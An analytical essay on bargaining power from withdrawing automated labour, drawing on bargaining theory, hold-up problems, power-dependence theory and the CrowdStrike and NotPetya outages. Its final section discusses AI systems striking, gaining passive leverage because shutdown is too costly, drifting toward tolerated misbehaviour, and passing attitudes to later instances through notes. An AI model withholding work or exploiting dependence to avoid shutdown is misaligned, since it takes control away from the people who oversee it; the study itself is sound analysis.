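# Bargaining power from withdrawing automated labour: who gains when economies depend on AI systems

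## How withholding work creates bargaining power

Automated labour is work that AI systems or robots do in place of people. An economy that relies on it for maintenance, deliveries and office services suffers when the work stops, and whoever can stop it may be able to ask for something in return for restarting it. Economists and sociologists studied this kind of power long before AI, in strikes, in dealings between a single seller and a single buyer, and in contracts where a supplier raises the price once the customer has no alternative. They studied people and firms, but most of their reasoning applies to any two parties that are both better off with the work than without it.

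In a city where AI systems plan and carry out repairs to lifts and water mains, route delivery vans, and process permits and payrolls for its offices, three parties might be able to stop that work. The systems themselves could refuse to do it, if they had aims that refusal would serve and some means of acting on them. The firm that operates the systems can switch them off or deny the city access. A government with authority over that firm can order a cut-off, perhaps because of a dispute with the city's country. These are separate sources of bargaining power, because the city's concessions would serve the systems' aims, the firm's shareholders, or the government's foreign policy, depending on who withheld the work.

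Withdrawal can be full or partial. In a full stoppage, there are no repairs, deliveries or permits. In a slowdown, the work continues but is late or done badly, and the city may be unable to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary fault. In a selective refusal, the party withdrawing work refuses one task, district or customer but keeps most of its earnings because most of the service still runs.

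Leverage is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose more from a stoppage than from giving way. To use it, somebody has to make a demand, and the other side has to expect the work to resume once it agrees. An interruption alone doesn't meet these conditions. If a data centre floods and a city's vans stop, the city learns how much it depends on them, but nobody has demanded anything and no concession would bring the vans back. A saboteur who wrecks the dispatch system may want only the damage. An extortionist who locks the system does demand a ransom, but he is selling relief from a harm he caused, whereas a party that bargains by withdrawal holds back work it was itself supplying. In a borderline case called passive leverage, a city puts up with an operator's terms, or with a system's odd behaviour, because switching the system off has become too disruptive. Nobody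 has threatened anything, but the city's tolerance comes from the same dependence.

### Nash's formula and a worked example

The standard way to quantify such a situation goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which includes negotiation between an employer and a union as an example. Nash assumed two highly rational, equally skilled bargainers who each know exactly what the other wants. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which rules out sabotage and leaves only the power to withhold cooperation. He measured each side's gain against what it would get if the two did not cooperate at all, which is called its outside option.

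Nash set out requirements that any reasonable settlement should meet. The bargainers should not pick a deal if another would make both better off. If they would pick a certain deal from a set of options, they should still pick it when some of the other options are removed. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. He proved that the only rule meeting all of these requirements is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. When the tenth thousand is worth roughly as much to each side as the first, this rule gives each side its outside option plus half of the surplus, which is whatever cooperation adds.

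Suppose the city and its provider together produce value worth 100 a day. Without the provider, the city could produce 60 using its fallback, the people, tools or rival systems that can take over the work. The provider could earn 5 elsewhere. The surplus is therefore 100 − 60 − 5 = 35. Each side gets half of it, 17.5, so the provider ends up with 5 + 17.5 = 22.5. The product rule gives the same answer. If the provider receives *p*, its gain is *p* − 5 and the city's gain is 40 − *p*. The product (*p* − 5)(40 − *p*) is largest when *p* is halfway between 5 and 40.

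If the city trains a reserve crew and signs up a second provider, so that its fallback is worth 90, the surplus falls to 5 and the original provider gets 7.5. The original provider's systems still work as well as before and contribute to the same total of 100.

| City alone | Provider alone | Surplus | Provider gets | City gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 35 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
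| 20 | 5 | 75 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 65 |

Every unit the city adds to its fallback reduces the provider's take by half a unit, and every unit the provider can earn elsewhere increases it by half a unit. In the last row, the provider has other customers waiting, so it gets more than in the first row even though there is less surplus to share.

The economist Rasmusen offers an intuition for why the surplus might split evenly, using a model in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness can break off the talks. The side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough. But the split need not be even. A common variant weights the two gains by bargaining power, and in the first row a provider with four-fifths of the weight would take 33, while one with a fifth would take 12. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*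 (2026) applies both versions to humans and AI systems as the two parties. The paper treats the systems as if they had preferences but makes no claim about their inner states. One of its few assumptions is that the division of resources depends on what each party would have without agreement. That is a modest assumption for an operator or a government but a larger one for an AI system, since someone must first show that the system has anything to gain or lose.

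### Endurance

The weights can come from patience rather than skill, as in a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with no limit on the number of offers. The player who receives an offer can accept it or, after a delay, make a counter-offer. Delay makes any deal worth less to both. Each player can work out what the other would get by holding out, so the opening offer is just good enough for the other side to accept, and they settle at once. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that when offers follow each other quickly, the players share the surplus in inverse proportion to the rates at which delay reduces a deal's value to them. If delay erodes value three times as fast for the city as for the provider, the provider takes three-quarters of the 35 and ends up with 31.25 instead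 of 22.5.

In a harsher version, each side loses a fixed amount for every day without agreement. The side that loses less per day then takes all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference. Real negotiators seldom know each other's losses so exactly, so this result is too much to expect of them.

The same assumption explains why nobody strikes in the basic model. Later theorists explain real stoppages by assuming that each side is unsure what the other wants, which makes a stoppage a costly way to find out.

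Patience also affects which number belongs in Nash's formula. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that the turn-taking model approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks collapse. The 60 in the example could be what the city has during the dispute or what it would have after leaving the provider for good. For a strike, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein use each side's income during the stoppage. An alternative elsewhere affects the outcome only if it is better than the deal the party would get anyway.

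Suppose instead that neither side gets anything while the systems stand idle, but that the city could move permanently to a rival worth 60. Without the rival, two equally patient sides would get 50 each. Because the city could get 60 by leaving, the provider has to concede 60 and keeps 40, well above the 22.5 of the first calculation. A rival worth 45 would change nothing, because the city would already get 50 by staying. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared how people bargained with this prediction, in which alternatives matter only if someone would take them up, and with the conventional use of Nash's formula. The first prediction performed well against the second. A repair crew that can start tonight therefore raises what the city has during a stoppage, while a rival that needs a year to install limits what the current provider can ask.

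### Threats that the other side believes

Stopping work completely would also cost the provider money. In the first row of the table, it would lose 17.5 a day, the difference between 22.5 and 5. Its threat to stop is credible if the other side believes it would carry out the threat despite that loss. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein write that an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the interest of the party that made it.

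The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." For example, a buyer willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet should accept $16,000. Union officials bind themselves similarly when they persuade their members that $2 an hour is within reach and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. They can then truthfully tell management that they could not get the members to accept $1.60.

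Some parties can bind themselves to a demand more easily than others. Schelling gave the example of a union that deals with many plants and faces a management with only one. The union can say that a concession here would weaken it everywhere else, and management has no such argument. An operator that serves hundreds of cities can make the same argument as the union. A government can point to a statute that its negotiators have no authority to change. Handing the talks to an agent with fixed instructions or its own incentives can also help. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) draws the parallel with AI agents that bargain on people's behalf, and perhaps with one another. Schelling stressed the danger that if both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they get the stoppage that neither wanted.

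A slowdown partly avoids the problem of credibility. Suppose the provider still receives its usual 22.5 but lets the work slip until the joint product falls to 85. The city cannot prove intent and keeps paying, which leaves it 62.5. It would have only 60 alone, so it does not end the contract. Restoring normal work would add 15, and an equal split of that gain would raise the provider's take to 30. The provider loses nothing during the slowdown, so its willingness to continue is easy to believe. But if the joint product falls by more than 17.5, the city does better alone. The figure of 30 is also not a firm prediction. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let each side's earnings during a disagreement depend on how both behave, and found that such bargaining can have several stable outcomes.

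### The hold-up problem

The city's fallback, treated so far as a given number, depends partly on the city's own earlier choices. Before it signs a contract, the city may have several bidders and a maintenance department, and its fallback may be worth 90. It then hires one provider, lets the mechanics go, and rebuilds its schedules and records around that provider's systems. A few years later the fallback is worth 60. When the contract comes up for renewal, the same formula gives the provider 22.5 instead of 7.5. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A party that has invested around one partner can face worse terms afterwards, because the investment is worth much less with anyone else.

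In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) describe a printing press owner who installs a press for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press itself. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer there would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and push the price down towards $3,500. The owner will probably accept the loss of almost $2,000 a day, since every alternative is worse.

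Here the customer forces worse terms on the supplier, and the authors thought the reverse at least as realistic. A publisher with no other press loses heavily if an edition fails to appear, so the press owner can ask for more than $5,500 and back the request by "alleging breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs". Such claims are hard to disprove in court. The owner can also threaten outright to remove the press. Removing it would break the contract and a judge might forbid it, but the threat can still work because a few days without printing already do serious harm. For the same reason, a contract only partly protects a city whose lifts have stopped, since a court takes time to enforce it.

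Klein and colleagues also noticed that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. They suggested this might be partly because a newspaper can't wait for another printer the way a book can. If the same holds for automated labour, those who depend on it will be most exposed to its withdrawal in urgent work, such as repairing a water main, and only slightly exposed in work that can wait a month.

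Suppliers have a reason for restraint, since a firm that exploits one customer may lose the future business of others. Klein and colleagues regarded this loss of goodwill as a major deterrent to cheating on contracts. Customers also protect themselves by keeping standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth their cost and by investing less in anything that ties them to one supplier. These precautions use up resources even if nobody ever makes a threat.

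### Dependence, and when it gives leverage

The sociologist Richard Emerson reached a more general rule that does not involve prices. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), he argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B cares about what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the expense and effort of doing so. Emerson did not specify how these two factors combine. He defined A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A can have power even while asking for nothing.

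Power is therefore always power over someone in particular, and the same party can be strong in one relation and weak in another. An operator may dominate the city that relies on it and still have to obey the government that can close it down. Dependence is also mutual. The operator depends on the city's payments, and a system depends on whoever supplies its electricity and hardware. Each side's bargaining power in a dispute therefore depends on the difference between the two dependencies.

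Emerson listed four ways an unbalanced relation can move back towards balance. The weaker side can come to want the goods less, or find other sources for them. It can give the stronger side more reason to value the relation. Or it can cut off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by joining with others in the same position, as workers do in a union. He explained authority similarly, as power that a group grants and limits to certain uses. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but they would turn against the dean if he ordered the professor to polish his car.

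Emerson's rule and the bargaining models together suggest what has to be in place before the withdrawal of automated labour yields much leverage:

- The loss must be large for the party that faces the demand, and larger than the cost of giving way. How far a stoppage in one task spreads through the rest of production depends on how easily other inputs can replace it.
- The fallback must be poor within the time that the stoppage lasts. A substitute that arrives after the city has conceded is no help in that dispute.
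- Those who could supply the work must act jointly. If one operator stops and a competitor takes over its customers, the competitor is the fallback. The same goes for a system that refuses a job while another system, or another copy of it, accepts. Strikes face this difficulty whenever an employer can hire replacements.
- The demand must be credible, which takes more than a believable threat. The other side has to know what would satisfy the demand, be able to grant it, and expect the work to resume afterwards.
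- No authority may be able to override the withdrawal in time. An operator that can reset or replace a refusing system does not need to bargain with it, and a government that can compel an operator to restore service does not need to pay its price. A court order that comes three weeks into a stoppage may be too late to count.

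## What would stop, and how fast, in maintenance, logistics and services

How much a city would concede to end a stoppage depends on how much harm each further day would do, which changes over time. Office services fail at once, because calls can't be answered or payments approved in advance. Missing deliveries do harm once shops and clinics have used up their stocks. Missed maintenance causes problems more slowly, since a lift that misses its service this week will probably still run next week.

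Suppose the city in the earlier example has handed most of this work to AI systems and robots, and at eight o'clock one Monday morning they all stop. The electricity stays on, and the vans, repair robots and records are still in place and undamaged, but for three months no system will plan, dispatch, approve or carry out any work. The systems themselves, an operator or a government might have caused the stoppage, but the first few days would look much the same to the city in each case.

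### How much of this work machines do now

No city depends on AI to this degree. Office services come closest, because language models answer routine customer questions, summarise documents, draft letters and write software. In September 2025 the chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company, said that AI agents had let him cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. But much service work is physical, and people still do nearly all of the nursing, cleaning and cooking.

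In logistics, robots move goods inside large warehouses. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025, but it also employed more than a million people, many of whom picked, packed and loaded goods. Driverless lorries are much rarer. The American company Aurora began running them commercially between Dallas and Houston in 2025, when human drivers still carried nearly all road freight.

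Of the three sectors, maintenance is the furthest from depending on automated labour. Software reads sensor data, predicts which part will fail and draws up the schedule, and drones or crawling robots do some of the inspections. A person then replaces the part. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about six million people in installation, maintenance and repair jobs in 2024. If every AI system stopped today, those people would lose mainly forecasts, schedules and help with paperwork.

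All three sectors already depend heavily on ordinary computers to record where things are and who may do what. AI services have had outages, but two failures of conventional software, neither of them a bargaining act, left fuller records of how physical work stops and restarts.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that guards business computers against attack. Windows machines that installed it crashed. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected machines belonged disproportionately to organisations that run critical services.

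Technicians had to get to each computer, restart it in safe mode and delete the bad file, because they could not send the repair over the internet. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online, according to The Star's *CrowdStrike’s CEO says 97% of sensors hit by outage back online* (2024). By 29 July, ten days after the update, the figure was about 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The number of connected sensors varies by about 1% from week to week even without an outage.

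Many organisations recovered much sooner than that. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, regularly probed the internet addresses of US hospitals to see which services stopped responding. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the hospital services whose downtime they measured, 58.1% were back within six hours and 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours. Over a fifth of the nearly 1,100 services that failed directly supported patient care, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring. Because the researchers probed from outside the hospitals, they couldn't tell whether nurses and doctors found a way round the failure.

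Delta Air Lines took far longer to recover. Its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, its chief executive said in OPB's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). On the Monday, three days after the CrowdStrike update, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30% of its operations, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200. Fortune (2024) put Delta's total at more than 7,000 cancellations before it returned to normal on the Thursday. Aircraft and crews were available, but the system that matched them had failed. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* explained that the airline could not reset its schedule because it could not see where its crews were.

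Parametrix, in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in the outage, and expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of it. Healthcare lost about $1.9 billion and airlines about $860 million, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix produced these estimates within days, before Delta had finished counting its losses. Delta put them at $500 million, which would be more than half of the airlines' total. By then Delta was publicly disputing with CrowdStrike and Microsoft who was to blame, so it had no reason to keep the number low.

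### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through Ukrainian tax software on a computer in Odessa. The most detailed account is *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Maersk had not divided its network into separate sections, so the malware spread worldwide within minutes. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the network, and by then 17 of the company's 76 ports had stopped working and customers could no longer book shipments. The attackers demanded payment through messages on the screens, but they had no way of restoring the files, so meeting their demand would not have ended Maersk's losses.

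Crane operators could not load or unload, and workers had to find temporary power for refrigerated containers before the contents spoiled. After some days at a standstill, employees at the affected ports began keeping records on paper and taking orders through WhatsApp and their own Gmail accounts. They also used Twitter and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017).

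Maersk reopened its main applications in less than a week, as Smith (2017) reported in *World’s Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take at least six months. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, whose consultants worked on the rebuild, reports more than 60,000 infected PCs and five weeks to rebuild everything. Snabe and Deloitte may be counting different things, since a company can restart its basic network well before it has restored every machine. Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months.

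Snabe also said that volume fell by only 20% while the company had almost no working IT, as Supply Chain Dive reported. That figure probably overstates how well manual work replaced the IT, because ships at sea kept sailing and customers had booked much of that cargo before the attack. A 20% loss over ten days would cut a quarter's volume by about 2%. In the third-quarter statement that appears in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, Maersk's chief executive said that volumes had fallen 2.5% in a market that grew by 5%, and he blamed the recovery from the attack. He said most of the impact came in July and August. So the loss of business seems to have lasted well beyond the ten days, although other causes may account for some of the gap.

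The attack cost Maersk $250–300 million, according to its *2017 Annual Report*, or about 1% of the year's revenue. Its container line still carried 3% more cargo in 2017 than in 2016. The cost figure leaves out other firms' losses. The head of one American trucking association put truckers' uncompensated costs alone in the tens of millions of dollars.

### From the first hour to the third month

The scenario needs some numbers of its own. The ones below are assumptions, chosen to show how differently the three sectors behave.

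If the remaining office staff can handle 20% of normal requests, each day adds 0.8 of a day's work to the backlog. Stock of *S* days lasts *S*/(1 − *f*) days, where *f* is the share of deliveries that still arrives, so shops with four days' stock and 40% of their usual deliveries run out after 4/0.6 days, or just under a week. If the city has 3,000 lifts and each working lift breaks down four times a year on average, about 33 break down each day at first. If the remaining human mechanics can repair ten a day, the number out of order after *t* days is about 2,090 × (1 − e^(−*t*/91)). Growth slows because a stopped lift cannot break down again.

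| Time since the stoppage began | Office backlog | Shop stock | Lifts out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | less than an hour's work | full | about 1 |
| Third day | 2.4 days' work | just over half | about 70 |
| Third week | 17 days' work | gone; 40% of deliveries arriving | about 430 |
| Third month | 72 days' work | gone; 40% of deliveries arriving | about 1,300 |

In the first hour, callers get no answer, payments wait for approval and clinics cannot open their patients' records. Driverless vans pull over with their loads on board. A lift mechanic might notice only that no new jobs have come in. Nobody knows yet whether this is a strike, a cut-off or a bad update. Waiting is sensible, since most of the hospital outages of July 2024 ended within hours. Anyone who wants a concession must therefore announce it and convince the city that the stoppage is deliberate.

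By the third day the city has to choose whom to serve first, so it moves office staff to hospitals and payroll and postpones permits. Fresh food and medicines that pharmacies order daily run out first, even if average shop stock looks adequate. Extra buying can also empty the shelves sooner. If people buy half as much again as usual while 40% of deliveries continue, four days' stock lasts 4/(1.5 − 0.4), or about 3.6 days. If the city could keep 80% of deliveries going, as Snabe's figure suggests Maersk did, and people shopped normally, the stock would last 20 days. A few dispatchers who can still plan routes by hand would make a large difference.

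In the third week, money becomes a problem even for firms that can still work, because those that cannot send invoices do not get paid. Maersk's freight-forwarding business, Damco, had a negative operating cash flow of $101 million in 2017, which Maersk attributed partly to the attack's effect on Damco's operations and invoicing. Hospitals offer the nearest precedent for an outage this long. When a cyberattack forces them to use paper and other manual procedures, they do so for an average of more than 24 days, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Hospitals can keep operating this way, but Tully and colleagues cite research linking such procedures with more medical errors.

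The Maersk and CrowdStrike outages are poor evidence for what would happen beyond this point. Most machines were running again by then, and everyone who could help had been helping. CrowdStrike published a fix, Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to customers, and as many as 600 Maersk and Deloitte employees worked at one recovery centre. A party that withholds work as leverage will not supply the fix, and it may block workarounds as they appear. Travellers in July 2024 could also try another airline, but a coordinated withdrawal would stop the competitors too. Maersk's staff also still knew how to do the job without the software. Snabe wrote in the annual report that the processes underlying shipping remained "largely manual, paper-based". A city that had relied on automated labour for ten years might have few people left who could do the work themselves.

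In other respects, the two failures make a withdrawal look worse than it has to be. NotPetya destroyed data, whereas an operator that only refuses service can keep everything intact and might restore most of the service on the day of a settlement. Neither case shows how long people will put up with hardship once they know somebody could end it, or whether they will blame the party that stopped the work or the officials who refuse to pay.

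By the third month the city has partly adapted by hiring and training clerks, dropping the permits it can do without and rationing deliveries. The table assumes no such adaptation, so it probably overstates the office backlog. But it underestimates breakdowns. More than two-fifths of the lifts are out, and the assumption of four breakdowns a year is too low by now, because machines that have missed their servicing fail more often. Rules can also shut machines down before they fail. If the law requires an inspection certificate and the system that issues certificates has stopped, a working lift has to close on the day its certificate expires.

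Withdrawing only office services therefore puts pressure on the city at once, but the city's fallback improves every week. The losses from withdrawing only maintenance take weeks to grow, which gives the city time to look for mechanics. Whether it finds them depends on how many people still know the trade. How far the losses spread through a national economy depends on what can replace the missing work.

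### The restart problem

Services don't all return as soon as a stoppage ends. In the automated city, a repair robot needs a job from the dispatch system, which accepts instructions only from users the identity system has approved. The identity system runs in a server room whose cooling has failed, and repairing the cooling requires a robot, so none of these systems can restart first. Electricity engineers face a similar problem after a general blackout, so they keep some power stations that can start without outside power.

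Maersk ran into a loop of this kind. About 150 servers called domain controllers held the map of its network and determined who could use which system. Staff had set them up to restore one another, but NotPetya wiped all of them at once except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Maersk had backups of most of its other servers, but without the surviving controller's data, the recovery team had no easy way to get at the company's logistical data.

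Such a design looks safe beforehand if failures are assumed to be independent. If each of 150 controllers had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of losing all of them would be one in 10 to the power of 150. But if there is a 1% chance of a single event that stops every copy, the chance of total loss is at least 1%, however many copies there are. A coordinated withdrawal is by definition such an event. A city that keeps two AI systems to check and repair each other therefore gains little if both come from the same operator or would join the same refusal.

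The same thing happened on a smaller scale in July 2024, when a CrowdStrike update caused an outage of Windows computers. Many firms encrypted their drives, so technicians needed recovery keys to open them. The outage itself kept some firms from getting their keys, as TechTarget reported in *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. The day after the update, CrowdStrike published what it called an experimental way to get past the recovery key prompt. Delta's backup systems also ran on Windows.

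The speed of recovery then depends on how quickly people can repair machines by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, Delta's 40,000 servers would need 10,000 hours of work. With a hundred technicians on duty around the clock, the job would take a little over four days, provided they could reach the machines and had the keys. A city that had laid off most of its technicians would take proportionately longer.

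Even after the machines are running again, their records may no longer match the world. Delta's delay came largely from not knowing where its crews were. Southwest Airlines had a similar problem in December 2022, when a winter storm disrupted its flights and problems with its crew-scheduling system prolonged the recovery. It cancelled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days, according to Fortune (2024). In the automated city, every paper delivery note and handwritten prescription has to go into the system before the software can plan properly again.

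Once restored, the systems would also have to clear a backlog. If they can work at 110% of the normal rate, they clear a tenth of a day's backlog each day. The 2.4 days of office work that pile up by the third day would take 24 days to clear, and the 17 days' worth that pile up by the end of the third week would take nearly six months. These are upper limits, because many requests would lapse in the meantime. More spare capacity would shorten the recovery, but an operator that sells efficiency has little reason to keep much capacity idle.

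The slow restart makes the threat of a stoppage more powerful, because even three days would cause weeks of disruption in the city. Once the stoppage is under way, much of that later disruption is unavoidable whatever the city decides, and giving way prevents only the additional losses from further days. A city that has held out for three weeks may therefore have less to gain from settling immediately than the size of its troubles suggests.

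## The view that machines could bargain for themselves

Skilled workers have often won better terms from employers who could not replace them. Similarly, an economy that cannot run without automated labour might have to give its machines something to keep them working.

Machines could gain bargaining power with or without intending to. In an active strike, systems withhold work to get something. They would need aims that last as long as the dispute, a way to communicate, enough joint action to do harm, and a demand that somebody could grant. Passive leverage comes from people's reluctance to switch a system off. It requires only that people depend on the system, and the argument for it is much older than AI.

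### The dependence argument

Samuel Butler made the argument in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery centuries earlier, after a scholar persuaded them that machines would come to rule humanity. The novel includes long extracts from his treatise, "The Book of the Machines". Much of it concerns whether machines could evolve and become conscious, but the argument about dependence doesn't rely on that. The scholar thinks people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and machine at once, along with the knowledge of how to make more. They also can't easily cut back, because people who use machinery wherever it is profitable do better than those who don't. Machines, he writes, "serve that they may rule". He concludes that people should destroy as many as they can spare while they still can, and the Erewhonians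 eventually scrap every invention of the previous 271 years.

Butler's claim that people would die out within six weeks without machines is weaker evidence of machines' bargaining power than it seems. A Victorian household depended on knives, but it was not at the mercy of whoever made them, because nobody could withdraw the knives it already owned. Butler's argument fits automated labour better than the machinery of his own time, because somebody has to keep supplying that labour every day.

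In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. They partly credit votes and consumer choices, but give more weight to the need for human labour. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and about 60% of US output has gone to labour for over a century. Those wages help fund the consumer spending that makes up about 70% of the US economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and so can be less responsive to them.

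If AI systems do the work instead of people, unions lose leverage because employers have an alternative, and a government with automated police no longer has to worry that officers will disobey. The process reinforces itself, because a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to firms that don't, and people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires a scheme or a power grab by AI systems.

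Emerson's rule is that one party's power equals the other's dependence, so people have less power over the economy when it depends on them less. Machines don't necessarily gain the power that people lose. A worker has leverage because she decides whether to supply her labour, but someone else may make that decision for a machine. Kulveit and colleagues, however, think much power could in effect pass to AI systems, because their work would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely.

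Dependence on AI labour could also grow much faster than dependence on any human workforce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a collection of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce, so a country that buys AI chips is in effect turning capital into labour. The paper focuses on competition between states and treats this labour as a strength of the country that has the chips. But as this labour grew, the country would become hard to run without it. Suppose a country's AI systems came to do three times as much work as its entire human workforce. If the systems stopped, human workers could replace at most a third of the lost work, even if they all left their current jobs to take over and still knew how to do it.

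Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the argument to the common reassurance that people can always switch a computer off. Their analysis traces how safeguards could fail and gives no probabilities. They argue that switching off works if people notice the danger in time, can find the parts that cause it, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last condition. An organisation may still have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, but leave it running because it has no replacement. They don't regard this as inevitable, since independent fallbacks, people who still have the relevant expertise and rehearsed changeovers all make switching off easier.

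### How much misbehaviour a city would tolerate

The earlier example allows a rough estimate of passive leverage. The city gets 77.5 a day under its contract and would get 60 from its fallback. Suppose the dispatch system starts choosing repairs in a way that leaves the city 2 a day worse off, the operator can't correct it, and a replacement takes 90 days to install.

If the city leaves the system running, it gets 75.5 a day. If it switches the system off, it gets 60 a day for 90 days, losing 15.5 a day, or 1,395 in all. The replacement then restores the missing 2 a day, so the city needs another 698 days, almost two years, to make up the loss. With a fallback worth 75 a day and the same contract, the city would lose only 45 and recover it in just over three weeks.

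In general, suppose the city normally gets *v* a day, its fallback is worth *f*, a replacement takes *T* days, and the officials who decide look *H* days ahead. Switching off pays only if the daily harm is greater than

(*v* − *f*) × *T* / *H*.

With the original fallback of 60, officials who look four years ahead should accept harm of up to about 1.1 a day. Those who look only one year ahead, perhaps because of an election, should accept up to 4.3, which is more than 5% of what the city gets. Passive leverage therefore grows as the fallback gets worse and as replacement gets slower, and it is greatest over officials who can't plan far ahead.

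Emerson would count this tolerance as power even though the system has made no demands. But the tolerance protects whatever the system does, so a fault that wastes electricity gets as much protection as behaviour that keeps the system in use for longer. This tolerance is no more a concession won by bargaining than a city's tolerance of faults in an old sewer that it can't afford to dig up.

The comparison with the sewer no longer holds if the system keeps learning. Suppose an operator trains the dispatch system on the reactions of officials, who object to large deviations but allow small ones. The system's behaviour can then drift towards the limit of what they tolerate. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that training can favour behaviour that increases a system's influence, even if the system doesn't want power in the way a person might. On this account, machines could get more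 of whatever their training favours without asking for it. They still could not demand more, hold out for a better offer or promise to behave in return for something, because these require bargaining.

### Aims that outlast a session

An operator usually runs a model as many separate copies, called instances. Each starts from the same state and, unless it has some form of memory, keeps nothing when its session ends. Human strikers remember from one day to the next what they refused to do and why, but an AI system would need another way to preserve its aims, such as leaving notes for later instances.

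Hall, Imas and Nguyen looked for such a carry-over in an experiment described in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. They told each AI that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions:

- **The work.** Half the AIs had their summary accepted quickly, with clear comments. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds of revision and never explained what was wrong.
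- **The pay.** Some AIs learned that all four workers received equal credits. Others learned that pay was unequal because of performance, because of a coin flip, or because a system operated by a human got more.
- **The manager.** Half had a respectful manager and half a curt one.
- **The stakes.** The experimenters warned half of the AIs that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

These conditions combine in 32 ways, and each combination had 115 sessions on average. Afterwards the AIs rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and their ratings changed most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Average ratings differed by about 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution, labour unions and the idea that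 AI companies owe their models fair treatment, but the other two models did not. Pay and the manager's manner made no large difference.

For Sonnet, the largest effect was 0.6 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the usual convention. That is compatible with a small change in ratings because the answers varied little between sessions. Even if Sonnet's ratings moved by the full 0.3 of a point, the standard deviation would be only about half a point. The change was fairly consistent, but it left the average AI's ratings close to what they would have been after easier work.

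A smaller follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether the attitudes could pass to later instances. AIs went through the same conditions and then wrote a short note for a future instance. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described what the work had been like. New instances read the notes and then did the easy version of the job. On average, those with a note from an overworked predecessor shifted in the same direction as that predecessor. Many working agents already save notes of this kind to reuse what they have learned.

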